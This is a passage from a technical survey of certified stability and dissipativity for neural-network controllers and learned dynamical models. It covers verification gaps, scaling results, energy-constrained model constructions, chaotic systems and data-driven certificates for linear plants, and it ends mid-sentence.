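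The proof also has a gap around the origin. Both sides of the performance condition are zero at x = 0 and d = 0, and α,β-CROWN can prove only strict inequalities. Junnarkar and colleagues therefore exclude all points with ‖x‖² + ‖d‖² below about 10⁻³, a ball of radius about 0.03. This hardly threatens invariance, because even full torque changes the speed by only about 0.2 rad/s in one step. But the gain bound no longer strictly follows. The proof does not rule out the rod wobbling inside the ball forever without any disturbance, in which case its output energy would grow without limit while the disturbance energy stayed at zero. The trained loop probably doesn't do this. A separate LMI for small states, where the motor never saturates and sin θ is almost equal to θ, might close the gap.

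The bounding boxes are a second weak point. For each candidate ρ, the program draws random points, keeps those with V ≤ ρ, and uses their extreme coordinates plus a small margin as the box for the verifier. A tight box saves time, but if part of the region lies outside it, the verifier has not checked the two conditions there.

The form of V offers a way to repair this. Since V is at least half of xᵀPx, every state in the region satisfies

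$$|x_i|\;\le\;\sqrt{2\rho\,(P^{-1})_{ii}} .$$

This gives a box that certainly contains the region, though each side may be up to √3 times as long as necessary. The verifier could check the two conditions on this larger box, or prove that V > ρ everywhere between the two boxes. The second check involves neither the plant nor the controller, so it should be quick. Without one of these checks, the reported areas depend on the sampling having found the true extremes, even if the bounds have no rounding error.

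### Larger systems

Lyapunov methods have been applied to larger systems, mostly by proving a simpler property. Yang and colleagues work in discrete time without disturbances and allow uncertainty only in the starting state. Some of their controllers do not receive the full state, so a second network estimates it from the measurements, and the verifier has to cover both the state and the estimation error. One of these controllers balances a pendulum using only the angle, with torque limited to a third of mgℓ, which is too weak to hold the rod still beyond about 19 degrees from vertical. Verification took 94 seconds. Their largest example is a planar quadrotor that keeps its height using a lidar sensor with six rays. Its closed loop has eight dimensions, and verification took 8.9 hours.

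Li and colleagues moved to continuous time, where the verifier must bound the product of the gradient of V with the plant's equations. Linear bounds on products are loose, so this is harder than the discrete-time check. Their training has two stages. The first is based on a theorem by Zubov, which describes the region of attraction exactly. For suitable constants a and p, the function

$$W(x_0)=\tanh\Bigl(a\int_0^\infty\|x(t)\|^p\,dt\Bigr)$$

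is below 1 where the trajectory from x₀ converges, provided that the integral is finite there, and equal to 1 where it does not. They train V to approximate W. Simulating every trajectory until it converges would be slow, so they simulate only a short stretch and use V's own estimate for the rest. V then also indicates where the region of attraction ends, and the program can draw training points from both sides of that boundary. For the cart with the pole, the region they finally found fills less than 1% of the training box, so almost all uniformly drawn points would have been outside.

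The second stage trains on counterexamples. On the cart, neither stage was enough by itself, but with both, all five training runs produced a verified controller. The certified region was about 330 times as large as the best earlier one. Junnarkar and colleagues took their method of enlarging the box from this paper.

Li and colleagues exclude a small sublevel set V ≤ c₁ around the origin, rather than a ball. The verifier proves that V falls wherever c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂ and that no trajectory leaves through the sides of the box. Every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ then enters the small set in finite time and stays there, so the guarantee covers the excluded set too. This formulation also avoids bisection. If the verifier finds a counterexample near one of the two limits, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ to exclude the point, and the boxes it has already checked remain valid.

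The method reached its limit at six dimensions. For a planar quadrotor, 58 hours of computation verified only the band between V = 0.2 and V = 0.20001. This proves that the set V ≤ 0.2 is forward-invariant, but not that the quadrotor settles inside it. For the 12-state quadrotor, the only evidence is that more than a million simulated trajectories all converged.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, bring disturbances back in. Their plant is dx/dt = f(x, u) + Gd with ‖d‖ ≤ ε(x), and the condition is

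$$\nabla V f(x,\pi(x))+\|\nabla V\,G\|\,\varepsilon(x)\;\le\;-\omega(x)\qquad\text{for }\|x\|\ge\mu,$$

where ω is positive away from the origin. The second term is the most that any allowed disturbance can add to the rate of change of V. The disturbance itself no longer appears, so the verifier's boxes need no extra dimensions for it. If the condition holds, every trajectory in the certified region ends up in a smaller sublevel set around the ball of radius μ and stays there. Like a storage function that leaks, V thus bounds the state under a lasting disturbance, but it gives no gain.

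For their pendulum, μ is 0.3, and the certified region covers 72% of the state box, compared with 29% for an earlier neural method. The motor is stronger than the one in Junnarkar and colleagues' experiments, with a torque limit of about 1.5 mgℓ instead of 1.02 mgℓ.

Their verifier relies on networks whose slopes cannot exceed a chosen limit. From this limit and the weights, they compute a bound H on the second derivatives. For a smooth function Φ on a box with centre c and half-widths v, this gives

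$$\Phi(x)\;\ge\;\Phi(c)-|\nabla\Phi(c)|\,v-\tfrac12H\|v\|^2 .$$

Halving each side of the box reduces the last term to a quarter, but only halves the error of a bound based on the slope alone. This difference matters most in high dimensions. In the worst case, proving an inequality for eight states with ten times the accuracy takes 10⁸ times as many boxes with slope bounds and 10⁴ times as many with second derivatives. These counts do not carry over directly to the decrease condition, which is not smooth because it contains the torque limit and a norm. Wei and colleagues therefore derive a special bound for it.

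Verifying the decrease condition took about 8 minutes for a six-state quadrotor and 9.5 hours for an eight-state robot arm. α,β-CROWN gave invalid numbers or an error on this condition for every system except the pendulum, so the comparison does not show how its bounds would perform on the larger systems.

The largest verified systems in this line of work are:

| Work | System | Dimensions | Proven property | Verification time |
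|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Quadrotor with lidar and state estimator | 8 | Convergence without disturbance | 8.9 h |
| Li and colleagues | Cart with pole | 4 | Convergence to a small set without disturbance | 21 h |
| Li and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | Invariance without disturbance | 58 h |
| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm | 8 | Convergence to a small set under disturbance | 9.5 h |
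| Junnarkar and colleagues | Pendulum and controller with memory | 4 | Invariance and gain bound under disturbance, except near the origin | 26 min |

The largest closed loop here that was checked for a dissipation inequality with a supply rate has four dimensions. Times from different papers are not directly comparable, because the networks, regions and computers differ. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, going from four states to six multiplied the time to check the decrease condition by 38, and going from six to eight multiplied it by 68. If each further pair of states multiplied it by about 70, a quadrotor with 12 states would take about five years.

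## Learned models of dynamics with limited energy growth

The certificates described so far assume that someone has written down the plant's equations. For many machines there are only recordings of what went in and what came out. Engineers then fit a network to the recordings and use it as a model of the plant,

$$x_{k+1}=\hat F(x_k,u_k),\qquad y_k=\hat H(x_k,u_k).$$

Here u contains everything that acts on the plant from outside, and the state x need not have physical meaning. To predict many steps ahead, the model starts each step from its previous prediction.

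### Small errors over many steps

Suppose the true system is x⁺ = 0.995x, and noise in the recordings leads to the model x⁺ = 1.005x. Each one-step prediction is off by 1% of the state, which is easy to miss. If both start from x = 1, the true state after 100 steps is 0.61 and the model predicts 1.65. After 1,000 steps, the values are 0.007 and 147.

A storage inequality imposed on a learned model prevents its state from growing without input, even if a growing model fits the data better. For the model x⁺ = ax, requiring that V = x² not rise without input limits the factor a to at most 1. If the fitted factor is above 1, the nearest permitted model is x⁺ = x. Starting from 1, this model still predicts 1 after 1,000 steps, so it is bounded but not accurate.

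Under a persistent bounded input, the gain supply rate lets V = ‖x‖² grow without limit unless V loses a fraction of its value at each step. Without this loss, the predicted state still grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps, whereas an unconstrained model's state may grow exponentially.

### The model's energy and the plant's

The dissipation inequality holds for the learned model but may not hold for the plant, so a controller that stabilises the model can fail on the plant. Suppose the plant is dx/dt = 0.1x + u, and training under a stability constraint produces the model dx/dt = −0.01x + u. The controller u = −0.05x drives the model's state to zero, but the plant's state grows like e^{0.05t}.

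*Data-driven identification of dissipative linear models for nonlinear systems* (2019) notes that ordinary fitting may give a non-dissipative model of a dissipative system, and that a dissipative model does not in general guarantee anything about the system. The paper's method fits a linear model and then changes its matrices until the model is dissipative. Under an additional condition, the nonlinear system has the same dissipativity property within some radius of the equilibrium. Larger changes to the matrices make this radius smaller.

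The constraint is therefore most useful when physics already guarantees the property, as in a plant made of masses, springs and friction. In that case, the constraint adds true information that a short recording may not contain.

### Early constructions

Port-Hamiltonian networks have the energy balance built into their equations:

$$\dot x=\bigl(J(x)-N(x)\bigr)\nabla H(x)^\top+G(x)u,\qquad y=G(x)^\top\nabla H(x)^\top .$$

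Networks represent the energy H and the matrices J, N and G. J is antisymmetric and moves energy around without changing the total, while N is positive semidefinite and describes friction. Differentiating H gives

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=-\nabla H\,N\,\nabla H^\top+y^\top u\;\le\;y^\top u ,$$

so the model is passive for all weights if H ≥ 0. For a unit mass on a spring, H is the mechanical energy and N has the friction coefficient as its only nonzero entry. The supply rate is always the passivity one, and the output must match G and H. An implementation from 2020, Dissipative SymODEN by Zhong, Dey and Chakraborty, also applies only to constant inputs, according to Xu and Sivaranjani (2023), in *Learning Dissipative Neural Dynamical Systems*.

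Drgoňa and colleagues (2022), in *Dissipative Deep Neural Dynamical Systems*, rewrite a network at each state as an affine map, x⁺ = A(x)x + b(x). If ‖A(x)‖ ≤ a < 1 and ‖b(x)‖ ≤ β everywhere, then ‖x⁺‖ ≤ a‖x‖ + β, so the state eventually stays within any radius above β/(1 − a), which is 10 when a = 0.9 and β = 1. The bias b acts as the supply. The condition excludes some stable systems, such as the linear system whose matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and 2 in the upper right corner, because the norm of that matrix is above one. Xu and Sivaranjani also note that the theory is for systems without inputs.

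*Learning Koopman Operator under Dissipativity Constraints* (2019) imposes quadratic dissipativity while fitting a linear Koopman model. Such a model replaces the state with nonlinear functions of the state whose values evolve almost linearly.

### Changing the weights after training

Xu and Sivaranjani start from a finished network and look for the nearest one that satisfies a matrix inequality. They assume that sensors measure the whole state, and they stack state and input into z = (x, u). A network with layers zⁱ = φ(Wᵢzⁱ⁻¹ + bᵢ) then predicts dz/dt. The procedure has three steps:

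1. Train the network without constraints.
2. Find the smallest change to the weights Wᵢ, as a sum of squares, for which the matrix inequality has a solution.
3. Fix the weights and retrain only the biases bᵢ on new data.

The last step cannot break the constraint, because the constraint applies to the difference between two trajectories, and the biases cancel in that difference.

The test system is a Duffing oscillator, a damped mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

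$$\dot x_1=x_2,\qquad \dot x_2=-x_2-(1+x_1^2)\,x_1+u .$$

The training data consist of 100 overlapping stretches of 6,000 points from three noisy simulated trajectories. The network has 16 hidden neurons and 128 weights, and step 2 changes the weight vector by 1.44 in length. In the published plots, the trajectory after step 3 lies close to the true trajectory and to the original network's. The paper reports no numerical prediction errors or running times.

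The certificate has a more serious problem. For any two trajectories with differences Δy and Δu, the paper defines incremental dissipativity by

$$\Delta y^\top Q\,\Delta y+2\,\Delta y^\top S\,\Delta u+\Delta u^\top R\,\Delta u\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{at every instant.}$$

There is no storage term, so the supply must be nonnegative at all times. The output is the state, so an experimenter can choose Δy and Δu independently. The inequality can therefore hold only if the block matrix with Q and R on its diagonal and S and Sᵀ off it is positive semidefinite, in which case the inequality holds for every system, stable or not.

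The reported solution has Q and R near −10⁻⁵I and S = ½I. The block matrix they form has an eigenvalue near −0.5, so the solution cannot satisfy the printed condition and does not show that the model is incrementally passive. The paper may contain a misprint, or the solver may have solved a different inequality.

Their central lemma could support a correct certificate, because it bounds quadratic expressions in both the network's input and its output. If the expression included the term −2ΔxᵀPΔẋ, it would equal the supply minus the rate of change of ΔxᵀPΔx. But the permitted activation slopes include zero, so the proof must also cover a network that always outputs zero. The state of that model never changes, and the model is not passive from u to x. The model would therefore need linear terms alongside the network, so that dx/dt equals Ax + Bu plus the network's output.

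### Replacing the part that changes the energy

Okamoto and Kojima (2024), in *Learning Deep Dissipative Dynamics*, use the nonlinear Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov conditions to correct the model at every state. They train networks f, g and h for the model

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)u,\qquad y=h(x),$$

along with another network ℓ(x), which determines how much energy the model dissipates. For a chosen storage function V and quadratic supply rate with R ⪰ 0, they replace f and g with

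$$f_{\rm d}=f-\frac{\nabla V^\top}{\|\nabla V\|^2}\bigl(\nabla V f-h^\top Qh+\|\ell\|^2\bigr),\qquad g_{\rm d}=g-\frac{\nabla V^\top}{\|\nabla V\|^2}\bigl(\nabla V g-2h^\top S+2\ell^\top\sqrt R\bigr).$$

The correction acts only along the gradient of V, so it leaves motion within a level set of V unchanged. For example, suppose V = ½‖x‖², the output is y = x, and the supply rate is the gain supply rate. If the network outputs the velocity f = (2, 3) at x = (1, 0), the corrected velocity is (−1 − ‖ℓ‖², 3). The motion around the circle stays the same, but the outward motion becomes inward.

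Inserting f_d and g_d into the rate of change of V gives

$$s(u,y)-\frac{dV}{dt}=\|\ell+\sqrt R\,u\|^2\;\ge\;0 ,$$

which is the dissipation inequality. The proof in the paper's appendix has the wrong sign in front of the square, but the formulas for f_d and g_d are correct.

With only one state, there is no motion within a level set, so ℓ determines everything. For V = ½x² and ℓ = −ax, the corrected model is

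$$\dot x=-(1+a^2)\,x+2\gamma a\,u .$$

Its gain is 2γa/(1 + a²) for a ≥ 0. This never exceeds γ, and equals γ at a = 1.

The corrected model is differentiable in the weights, so gradient descent can train it. Each training step simulates the corrected model with Euler's method, compares its outputs with the data, and differentiates through the simulation. One penalty keeps f and g near their corrected versions, and another keeps h from collapsing to zero early in training, but neither affects the guarantee. The user supplies V, which is less restrictive because the state coordinates are learned, but V = ½‖x‖² still rules out an energy with several separate minima.

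The first test is a linear mass, spring and damper with all constants equal to one. The networks train on 100 or 1,000 signals made of rectangular pulses, each 100 steps long. The errors below are root mean squares, averaged over five training runs:

| Training signals | Test input | Unconstrained | Stable without input | Gain limit | Energy balance | Dissipative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Rectangles | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.194 | 0.077 | 0.212 |
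| 100 | Steps | 0.205 | 0.240 | 0.225 | 0.046 | 0.197 |
| 100 | Random walks | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.068 | 0.023 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 | Rectangles | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | Steps | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | Random walks | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.021 |

Only the energy-balance model is significantly better than the unconstrained one, and only with 100 signals, not with 1,000. It satisfies the dissipation inequality with equality, for a supply rate that already includes the damper's losses, so the user must enter the true friction coefficient. This information probably explains much of the improvement.

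When step inputs last 1,000 time steps, longer than the inputs used in training, some of the unconstrained network's predictions diverge, while the dissipative model's predictions remain bounded.

On damped pendulums with two or three links, the unconstrained model and the one that is stable only without input both begin to diverge after about 200 steps. The stability correction leaves g unchanged, so nothing limits the second model's response to a torque. The gain-limited and dissipative models stay bounded in these tests, but their supply rates alone do not prove that they always will. For the dissipative model, the supply rate is ωu − cω², where u is the torque, ω is the speed of the first joint and c is its friction coefficient. This rate can reach u²/(4c), so under a constant torque the bound on V grows in proportion to time.

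The constraints make almost no difference on pendulum signals of the same length as those in training. Four of the 48 comparisons with the unconstrained network show a significant improvement, the largest from 0.272 to 0.250.

In the third test, with V = ½‖x‖² and γ² = 2, the models predict the flow at 16 points behind a cylinder from the inflow at 16 points. With 100 training signals, the error is 0.117 for the dissipative model and 0.058 for the unconstrained one. With 200, the errors are 0.090 and 0.098 respectively, and they vary widely between runs. The dissipative model predicts better on longer signals of a different shape.

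Training a dissipative model takes 1.7 to 2.8 times as long as training an unconstrained one. For the three-link pendulum with 1,000 signals, it takes 21 GPU hours instead of 7.5.

Two numerical problems can break the guarantee. First, the formulas divide by ‖∇V‖², which is zero at the minimum of V, so the corrected velocity can become arbitrarily large near that point unless h and ℓ vanish there too. Second, the inequality holds in continuous time, but the program takes Euler steps. For a unit mass on a unit spring, a step of 0.1 s makes the simulated oscillation grow if the friction coefficient is below 0.1, even though the continuous system loses energy.

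### A discrete-time network with the inequality built in

Luong and Moon (2026), in *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, avoid the second problem by imposing the inequality on the discrete-time model itself. Their network has several layers, whose activations we stack into one vector w:

$$x^{+}=Bw+b_x,\qquad w=\phi(W_1x+W_2w+W_uu+b),\qquad y=Cx+Du+b_y .$$

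W₂ connects each layer to the next, so w can be computed layer by layer. The guarantee is incremental, with V = ΔxᵀPΔx for the difference Δx between two trajectories. For activations with slopes between 0 and 1, such as tanh, it is enough that

$$\begin{bmatrix}P+C^\top QC&-\tfrac12W_1^\top\Lambda&C^\top(S+QD)\\ \star&\Lambda-\tfrac12(\Lambda W_2+W_2^\top\Lambda)-B^\top PB&-\tfrac12\Lambda W_u\\ \star&\star&R+D^\top S+S^\top D+D^\top QD\end{bmatrix}\succ0 ,$$

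where the stars repeat the entries above the diagonal, and Λ is diagonal and positive. Multiplying from both sides by (Δx, Δw, Δu) gives

$$V(\Delta x)-V(\Delta x^{+})+s(\Delta u,\Delta y)+\Delta w^\top\Lambda(\Delta w-\Delta v)\;>\;0 ,$$

where Δv is the difference in the activations' inputs. Each entry of Δw lies between zero and the matching entry of Δv, so the last term is never positive. Dropping it leaves the incremental dissipation inequality.

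The derivation is therefore correct, but the paper is inconsistent about the sign of Q. Its definition requires Q ⪯ 0, while its example for an L2 gain of ξ gives Q = +I/ξ. The example should have Q = −I/ξ, with S = 0 and R = ξI. With the printed sign, the supply increases with the output, so the inequality admits unstable systems. For example, x⁺ = 2x with y = x satisfies it with V = Δx²/(3ξ). The paper's recipe for D also omits an inverse, since R − SQ₁Sᵀ should be R − SQ₁⁻¹Sᵀ.

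To satisfy the matrix inequality without a solver, the training program proceeds much like the recurrent equilibrium networks, which also obtain their parameters from a positive definite matrix:

1. It chooses D so that the lower right block is positive definite.
2. From freely trainable matrices, it computes a positive semidefinite matrix H that accounts for the third row and column.
3. It reads P and W₁ off the blocks of H. Only the first layer sees the state, so the other entries of W₁ must be zero. The program deletes them and adds enough to the diagonal to compensate.
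4. It chooses Λ as a multiple of the identity that is large enough for the middle block, and divides by it to obtain the weights.

Since the last step divides by Λ, a large Λ makes the weights small, and signals may fade from layer to layer. Adding an identity connection between successive layers reduces the error on the mass-spring-damper system from 0.050 to 0.031.

Because the matrix inequality is strict, the model is stable as well as having the chosen dissipativity property. With the passivity supply rate, V shrinks by a fixed fraction at each step when two trajectories have the same input, so the trajectories converge to each other. The state also stays bounded when the inputs are bounded.

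Passivity is also restrictive in discrete time, because the lower right block becomes ½(D + Dᵀ), which is positive definite only if the output responds to the input in the same step. The velocity of a mass does not respond in the same step if it is measured before the force acts, so data that pair each force with the earlier velocity conflict with the constraint even when they are recorded without error.

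The tests compare this network with the same architecture without the constraint, for a mass on a spring and two robot arms. The mean errors, multiplied by 100, are:

| System | Samples | Noise | Unconstrained | Dissipative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and spring | 100 | yes | 38.9 | 14.3 |
| Mass and spring | 100 | no | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| Mass and spring | 200 | yes | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Mass and spring | 200 | no | 2.5 | 3.1 |
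| Two-joint arm | 100 | yes | 32.8 | 15.3 |
| Two-joint arm | 100 | no | 23.2 | 14.7 |
| Two-joint arm | 200 | yes | 10.3 | 11.2 |
| Two-joint arm | 200 | no | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Three-joint arm | 100 | yes | 20.0 | 6.9 |
| Three-joint arm | 100 | no | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Three-joint arm | 200 | yes | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Three-joint arm | 200 | no | 2.4 | 5.8 |

The constraint helps in all six cases with 100 samples, but in only one with 200. With 200 samples, it more than doubles the error for the three-joint arm without noise. More data improves the dissipative network only slightly on that arm, which suggests that the remaining error comes from the constraint.

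All three test systems are linear. The arms obey Mq̈ + Dq̇ + Kq = τ with constant matrices, whereas a real arm's inertia depends on its posture. The tests therefore do not show how the method performs on nonlinear dynamics, and a passive linear model would have been a useful baseline.

Luong and Moon also ran Okamoto and Kojima's code on these systems. Its errors were 0.108, 0.15 and 0.10, compared with 0.031, 0.11 and 0.058 for the discrete-time network. The discrete-time network took seven to nine minutes to train, and the unconstrained network took four to seven minutes. Okamoto and Kojima's method took four to seven hours because it must simulate a differential equation in every training step. The computation needed for the discrete-time construction grows with the cube of the total number of neurons, which was only 64 here.

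### Guarantees on part of the state space

All these constructions impose their inequality at every state, which excludes systems that are well behaved only near an equilibrium. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (2024) notes that global conditions may be impossible to satisfy, for example when the plant is unstable and its inputs are bounded.

In *Learning the dynamics of nonlinear systems with regional stability guarantees*, Frank, Shakib and Staab (2026) train a recurrent network with a stability guarantee for part of the state space. According to the University of Stuttgart's *Guaranteeing Stability and Generalization in Neural Network Models for Dynamical Systems* (2026), the network uses the deadzone activation, and LMI constraints certify that a set of states is forward-invariant.

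The deadzone function dz(v) is zero for |v| ≤ 1 and continues with slope one outside this interval. A small example shows why it suits regional guarantees:

$$x^{+}=0.5\,x+\mathrm{dz}(x)+u .$$

Without input, the state halves at every step while |x| ≤ 1. It grows without limit once |x| exceeds 2, since x⁺ = 1.5x − 1 for x > 1. The system therefore has no global stability certificate, and a method that imposes one must misrepresent the dynamics.

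The generalised sector condition compares the deadzone with a second linear function gv, whose slope g the solver may choose:

$$\mathrm{dz}(v)\bigl(\mathrm{dz}(v)-gv\bigr)\le0\qquad\text{whenever }|v-gv|\le1 .$$

For v = x and 0 ≤ g < 1, this means dz(x) lies between 0 and gx as long as |x| ≤ 1/(1 − g). One undisturbed step then multiplies x by at most 0.5 + g, which proves convergence for any g below 0.5. As g approaches 0.5, the certified interval approaches |x| < 2, the whole region of attraction.

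The choice of g also determines how large the input can be while the region stays invariant. At g = 0, the interval |x| ≤ 1 is invariant for inputs up to 0.5. At g = 0.4, the interval grows to |x| ≤ 1.67, but the input limit falls to 0.17. In larger networks, g becomes a matrix, and solving an LMI can give both the matrix and the region, so the engineer does not have to guess an interval for each neuron.

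In numerical tests, the method identified systems that globally constrained methods failed to identify. The guarantee holds only if a prediction starts in the certified set and its inputs stay within the assumed limits.

The University of Stuttgart also describes a model by Frank, Holicki, Scherer and Staab (2026) that adds a recurrent network to a linear approximation. The linear part captures the main behaviour, and the network learns the rest. Constraints on the parameters make the model dissipative, and its predictions are more accurate for kinds of input not seen in training.

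### When the assumption is wrong

The two-link pendulum experiment includes a model with a wrong energy balance. Friction acts at both joints, but the data contain only the motion of the first, so the balance leaves out the energy lost at the second. With 100 training signals, this model's error on rectangular inputs is 0.163, compared with 0.093 for the unconstrained network. With 1,000 signals, both errors are 0.038.

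The assumption was still false with more data. Each signal lasts only one second, and a model constrained to conserve energy may reproduce an apparent loss by moving energy into parts of the state that barely affect the output. That energy could return to the output in longer predictions, so a good fit on short signals does not confirm the supply rate.

A wrong storage function can do more damage than a wrong supply rate. Suppose we model the pendulum rod from the first section without its controller, measure the state x from the upright position, and choose V = ½‖x‖². If the supply is zero without torque, the model must predict that ‖x‖ never grows, so a rod released at rest with a slight lean never leans further than it did at the start. The real rod falls, and a small lean soon doubles about every 0.21 s. A controller designed on this model might apply no torque. The passivity assumption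 is harmless, because the rod is passive with its energy as the storage function, and that energy is lowest when the rod hangs down.

An assumption can also be true but too tight. The F-16 models of Revay and colleagues became less accurate as the permitted gain fell. Training models with several bounds and comparing their error on held-out data can reveal this problem, but not how the real system responds to unrecorded inputs.

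### Chaotic systems and absorbing sets

In work on chaos and turbulence, "dissipative" instead means that the system has an absorbing set, a bounded set that every trajectory enters and never leaves. The system need not have an input or an output.

The Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in a heated fluid, is the standard example:

$$\dot x=10(y-x),\qquad \dot y=x(28-z)-y,\qquad \dot z=xy-\tfrac83z .$$

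Take V = x² + y² + (z − 38)². The products xy and xyz cancel in its rate of change, and completing a square in z gives

$$\frac{dV}{dt}\;\le\;-2V+\tfrac83\cdot38^2\;\approx\;-2V+3851 .$$

This is the inequality for a leaking storage function, with a constant in place of the disturbance. Every trajectory therefore enters any ball around (0, 0, 38) with radius greater than √1925 ≈ 44. Inside the ball, V may rise and fall forever, and two neighbouring trajectories separate on average like e^{0.9t}, so no model can predict the state far ahead. Forcing the model to be incrementally stable would remove the chaos. A model can still reproduce the long-run statistics, such as the average of z, if its trajectories remain bounded.

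Training a model on recordings of a chaotic system does not ensure that the model stays bounded. The recordings come almost entirely from the attractor, the set to which the system's trajectories settle, so the model has little data from which to learn how to return if a prediction error pushes it off the attractor.

Zongyi Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dissipative Dynamics in Chaotic Systems*, add artificial training points in a shell around the data, and train the model to move them inwards, from x to λx with λ < 1. This makes divergence less likely but proves nothing about the states between the points. A stricter version blends the learned map with the contraction:

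$$x^{+}=\bigl(1-\chi(\|x\|)\bigr)\hat F(x)+\chi(\|x\|)\,\lambda x .$$

The weight χ is near 0 on the data and near 1 far away. If χ equals 1 beyond some radius r, every trajectory that starts outside the ball of radius r eventually enters it. A single step from inside that ball can reach at most some distance M from the origin, because a continuous map on a closed ball is bounded. The ball whose radius is the larger of r and M is therefore absorbing. M may be far larger than the attractor, and computing a reliable value for it requires bounds on the network like those used in branch and bound. The paper's experiments range up to a turbulent two-dimensional flow with a Reynolds number of 5,000.

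Tang, Sapsis and Azizan (2024), in *Learning Chaotic Dynamics with Embedded Dissipativity*, learn the energy function V along with the dynamics and correct the predicted velocity f. With a decay rate α > 0 and a level c > 0, a correction of this kind has the form

$$f_{\rm d}=f-\frac{\nabla V^\top}{\|\nabla V\|^2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\nabla V f+\alpha(V-c)\bigr).$$

The model satisfies dV/dt ≤ −α(V − c), so V falls towards c from above and never rises past c from below. The model differs from f only where f would violate this inequality. If V is zero at its minimum and its gradient is nonzero everywhere else, the ReLU outputs zero near the minimum, so the division by ‖∇V‖² is not a problem there.

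For the Lorenz system, the exact equations satisfy the inequality with α = 2 and c ≈ 1925, so the correction would leave a perfect model unchanged. Tang and colleagues test their method on larger chaotic systems, including Lorenz 96, a model of weather around a circle of latitude. They also use the set V ≤ c as an outer estimate of the attractor. If c is much too large, the estimate gives little information, and the model may enter states that the real system never reaches.

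The guarantee does not fix the statistics either. A model whose trajectories all come to rest at one point satisfies the same inequality.

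## Guarantees when the plant's equations are unknown

A certificate for a learned model applies to the plant only if the difference between the two has a known bound. For a linear plant, noisy measurements can provide this bound, and a certificate from an LMI then holds for every plant that fits the measurements. For nonlinear plants, researchers have trained networks to represent the storage function and the supply rate, and derived the controller from them. If the plant is known from physics to be passive, a controller that is passive by design needs neither recorded data nor exact plant parameters.

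### Every linear plant that fits the data

The plant x⁺ = ax + bu with a = 0.5 and b = 1 has a gain from u to x of b/(1 − a) = 2. An engineer who knows neither a nor b starts at x = 1, applies u = 0 and measures 0.5. This determines a but not b, so the gain could still have any value. She then applies u = 1, measures 1.25 and can calculate that b = 1.

For a linear plant with n states and m inputs, let the columns of X, U and Y be the recorded states, inputs and outputs, and those of X⁺ the states one step later. *Data-driven dissipativity analysis* (van Waarde, Camlibel and colleagues, 2021) proves that data can certify a gain or passivity only if X stacked on U has rank n + m. If the rank is lower, the recording misses some direction in the space of states and inputs. We can then change the plant matrices A and B in that direction without changing AX + BU, the fit to X⁺. One of the altered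 plants stays at the same state while the supply is negative, which no storage function permits.

If the rank condition holds and the data contain no noise, the test for a gain of γ is the LMI

$$X^\top PX-X^{+\top}PX^{+}+\gamma^2U^\top U-Y^\top Y\succeq0,\qquad P\succeq0 .$$

The diagonal entries are the dissipation inequality at each recorded step. The full matrix inequality extends it to all weighted combinations of those steps, which include every possible pair (x, u). But data with this property also determine A and B uniquely, so without noise the test is equivalent to identifying the plant and solving the ordinary LMI.

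With noise w_k in each step, many plants fit. If the engineer knows that Σw_kw_kᵀ ⪯ Φ, they are all the pairs (A, B) with

$$\sum_{k}(x_{k+1}-Ax_k-Bu_k)(x_{k+1}-Ax_k-Bu_k)^\top\;\preceq\;\Phi .$$

This condition is quadratic in A and B, as is the dissipation inequality. The matrix S-lemma, a version of the S-procedure for unknown matrices, combines the two with a single multiplier. Van Waarde and colleagues use it to derive an LMI that has a solution exactly when one common storage function certifies every plant that fits the recording. Its unknowns are the inverse of P and the multiplier, so a longer recording doesn't make the LMI larger.

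Suppose the engineer in the example knows only that |w_k| ≤ 0.1. The noise energy over two steps is then at most 0.02, and the plants consistent with the data form an ellipse in the plane of a and b. The largest gain among them is 2.68, and V = 2.69x² certifies it for the whole ellipse. Bounding the noise at each step separately would allow a gain of at most 2.63, so part of the difference from the true gain of 2 comes from using a single bound on the energy.

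More data help only up to a point. If she repeated both measurements a thousand times with the same results, the allowed noise energy would also grow a thousandfold, and the ellipse would stay the same. Koch, Berberich and Allgöwer (2020), in *Provably robust verification of dissipativity properties from data*, ran such a test on a random plant with five states and a true gain of 11.44. Every certified gain was above the true one. Longer recordings generally brought the certified gain closer to the true one, and more noise moved it further away.

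The form of the noise bound also matters. Setting Φ = εI allows noise energy ε in every state direction at once, so the total for n states can reach nε. *A New Noise Model for Data-driven Control* (2026) instead uses generalised bounds on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squares of all noise entries.

These tests need measurements of the whole state. If only inputs and outputs are available, the last few of each can serve as the state. Van Waarde, Coulson and Padoan (2026), in *From time series to dissipativity of linear systems with dynamic supply rates*, treat this case without noise. They assume that the plant is controllable and that the engineer knows an upper bound on its lag, the number of successive outputs needed to learn all that outputs can reveal about the state. Certifying passivity or a gain again requires data that identify the plant uniquely. They also caution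 that some earlier tests cover only a finite window. For example, the unstable plant x⁺ = 2x + u, started from rest, meets a gain bound of one over its first two steps.

Finding a stabilising controller can take less data than certifying a gain. *Data-Driven Stabilization Using Prior Knowledge on Stabilizability and Controllability* (2025) gives n samples as the minimum for noise-free data, compared with n + m for dissipativity. Suppose the only data from a plant with one state is a single step, in which the input u = −0.7 takes the state from x = 1 to x = 0.5. Every plant that fits this step has a − 0.7b = 0.5, so the controller u = −0.7x halves the state at each step even though a and b remain unknown.

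### A known network on an unknown linear plant

Zhang, Coulson and Xu (2026), in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, combine such data with Yin and colleagues' sector constraints. The engineer knows the network's weights but not the plant's matrices. Given n + m recorded steps of full rank, any pair (x, u) is a weighted sum of the recorded pairs. Collect the weights in a vector g, so that x = Xg and u = Ug. Without noise, the next state is X⁺g, and therefore

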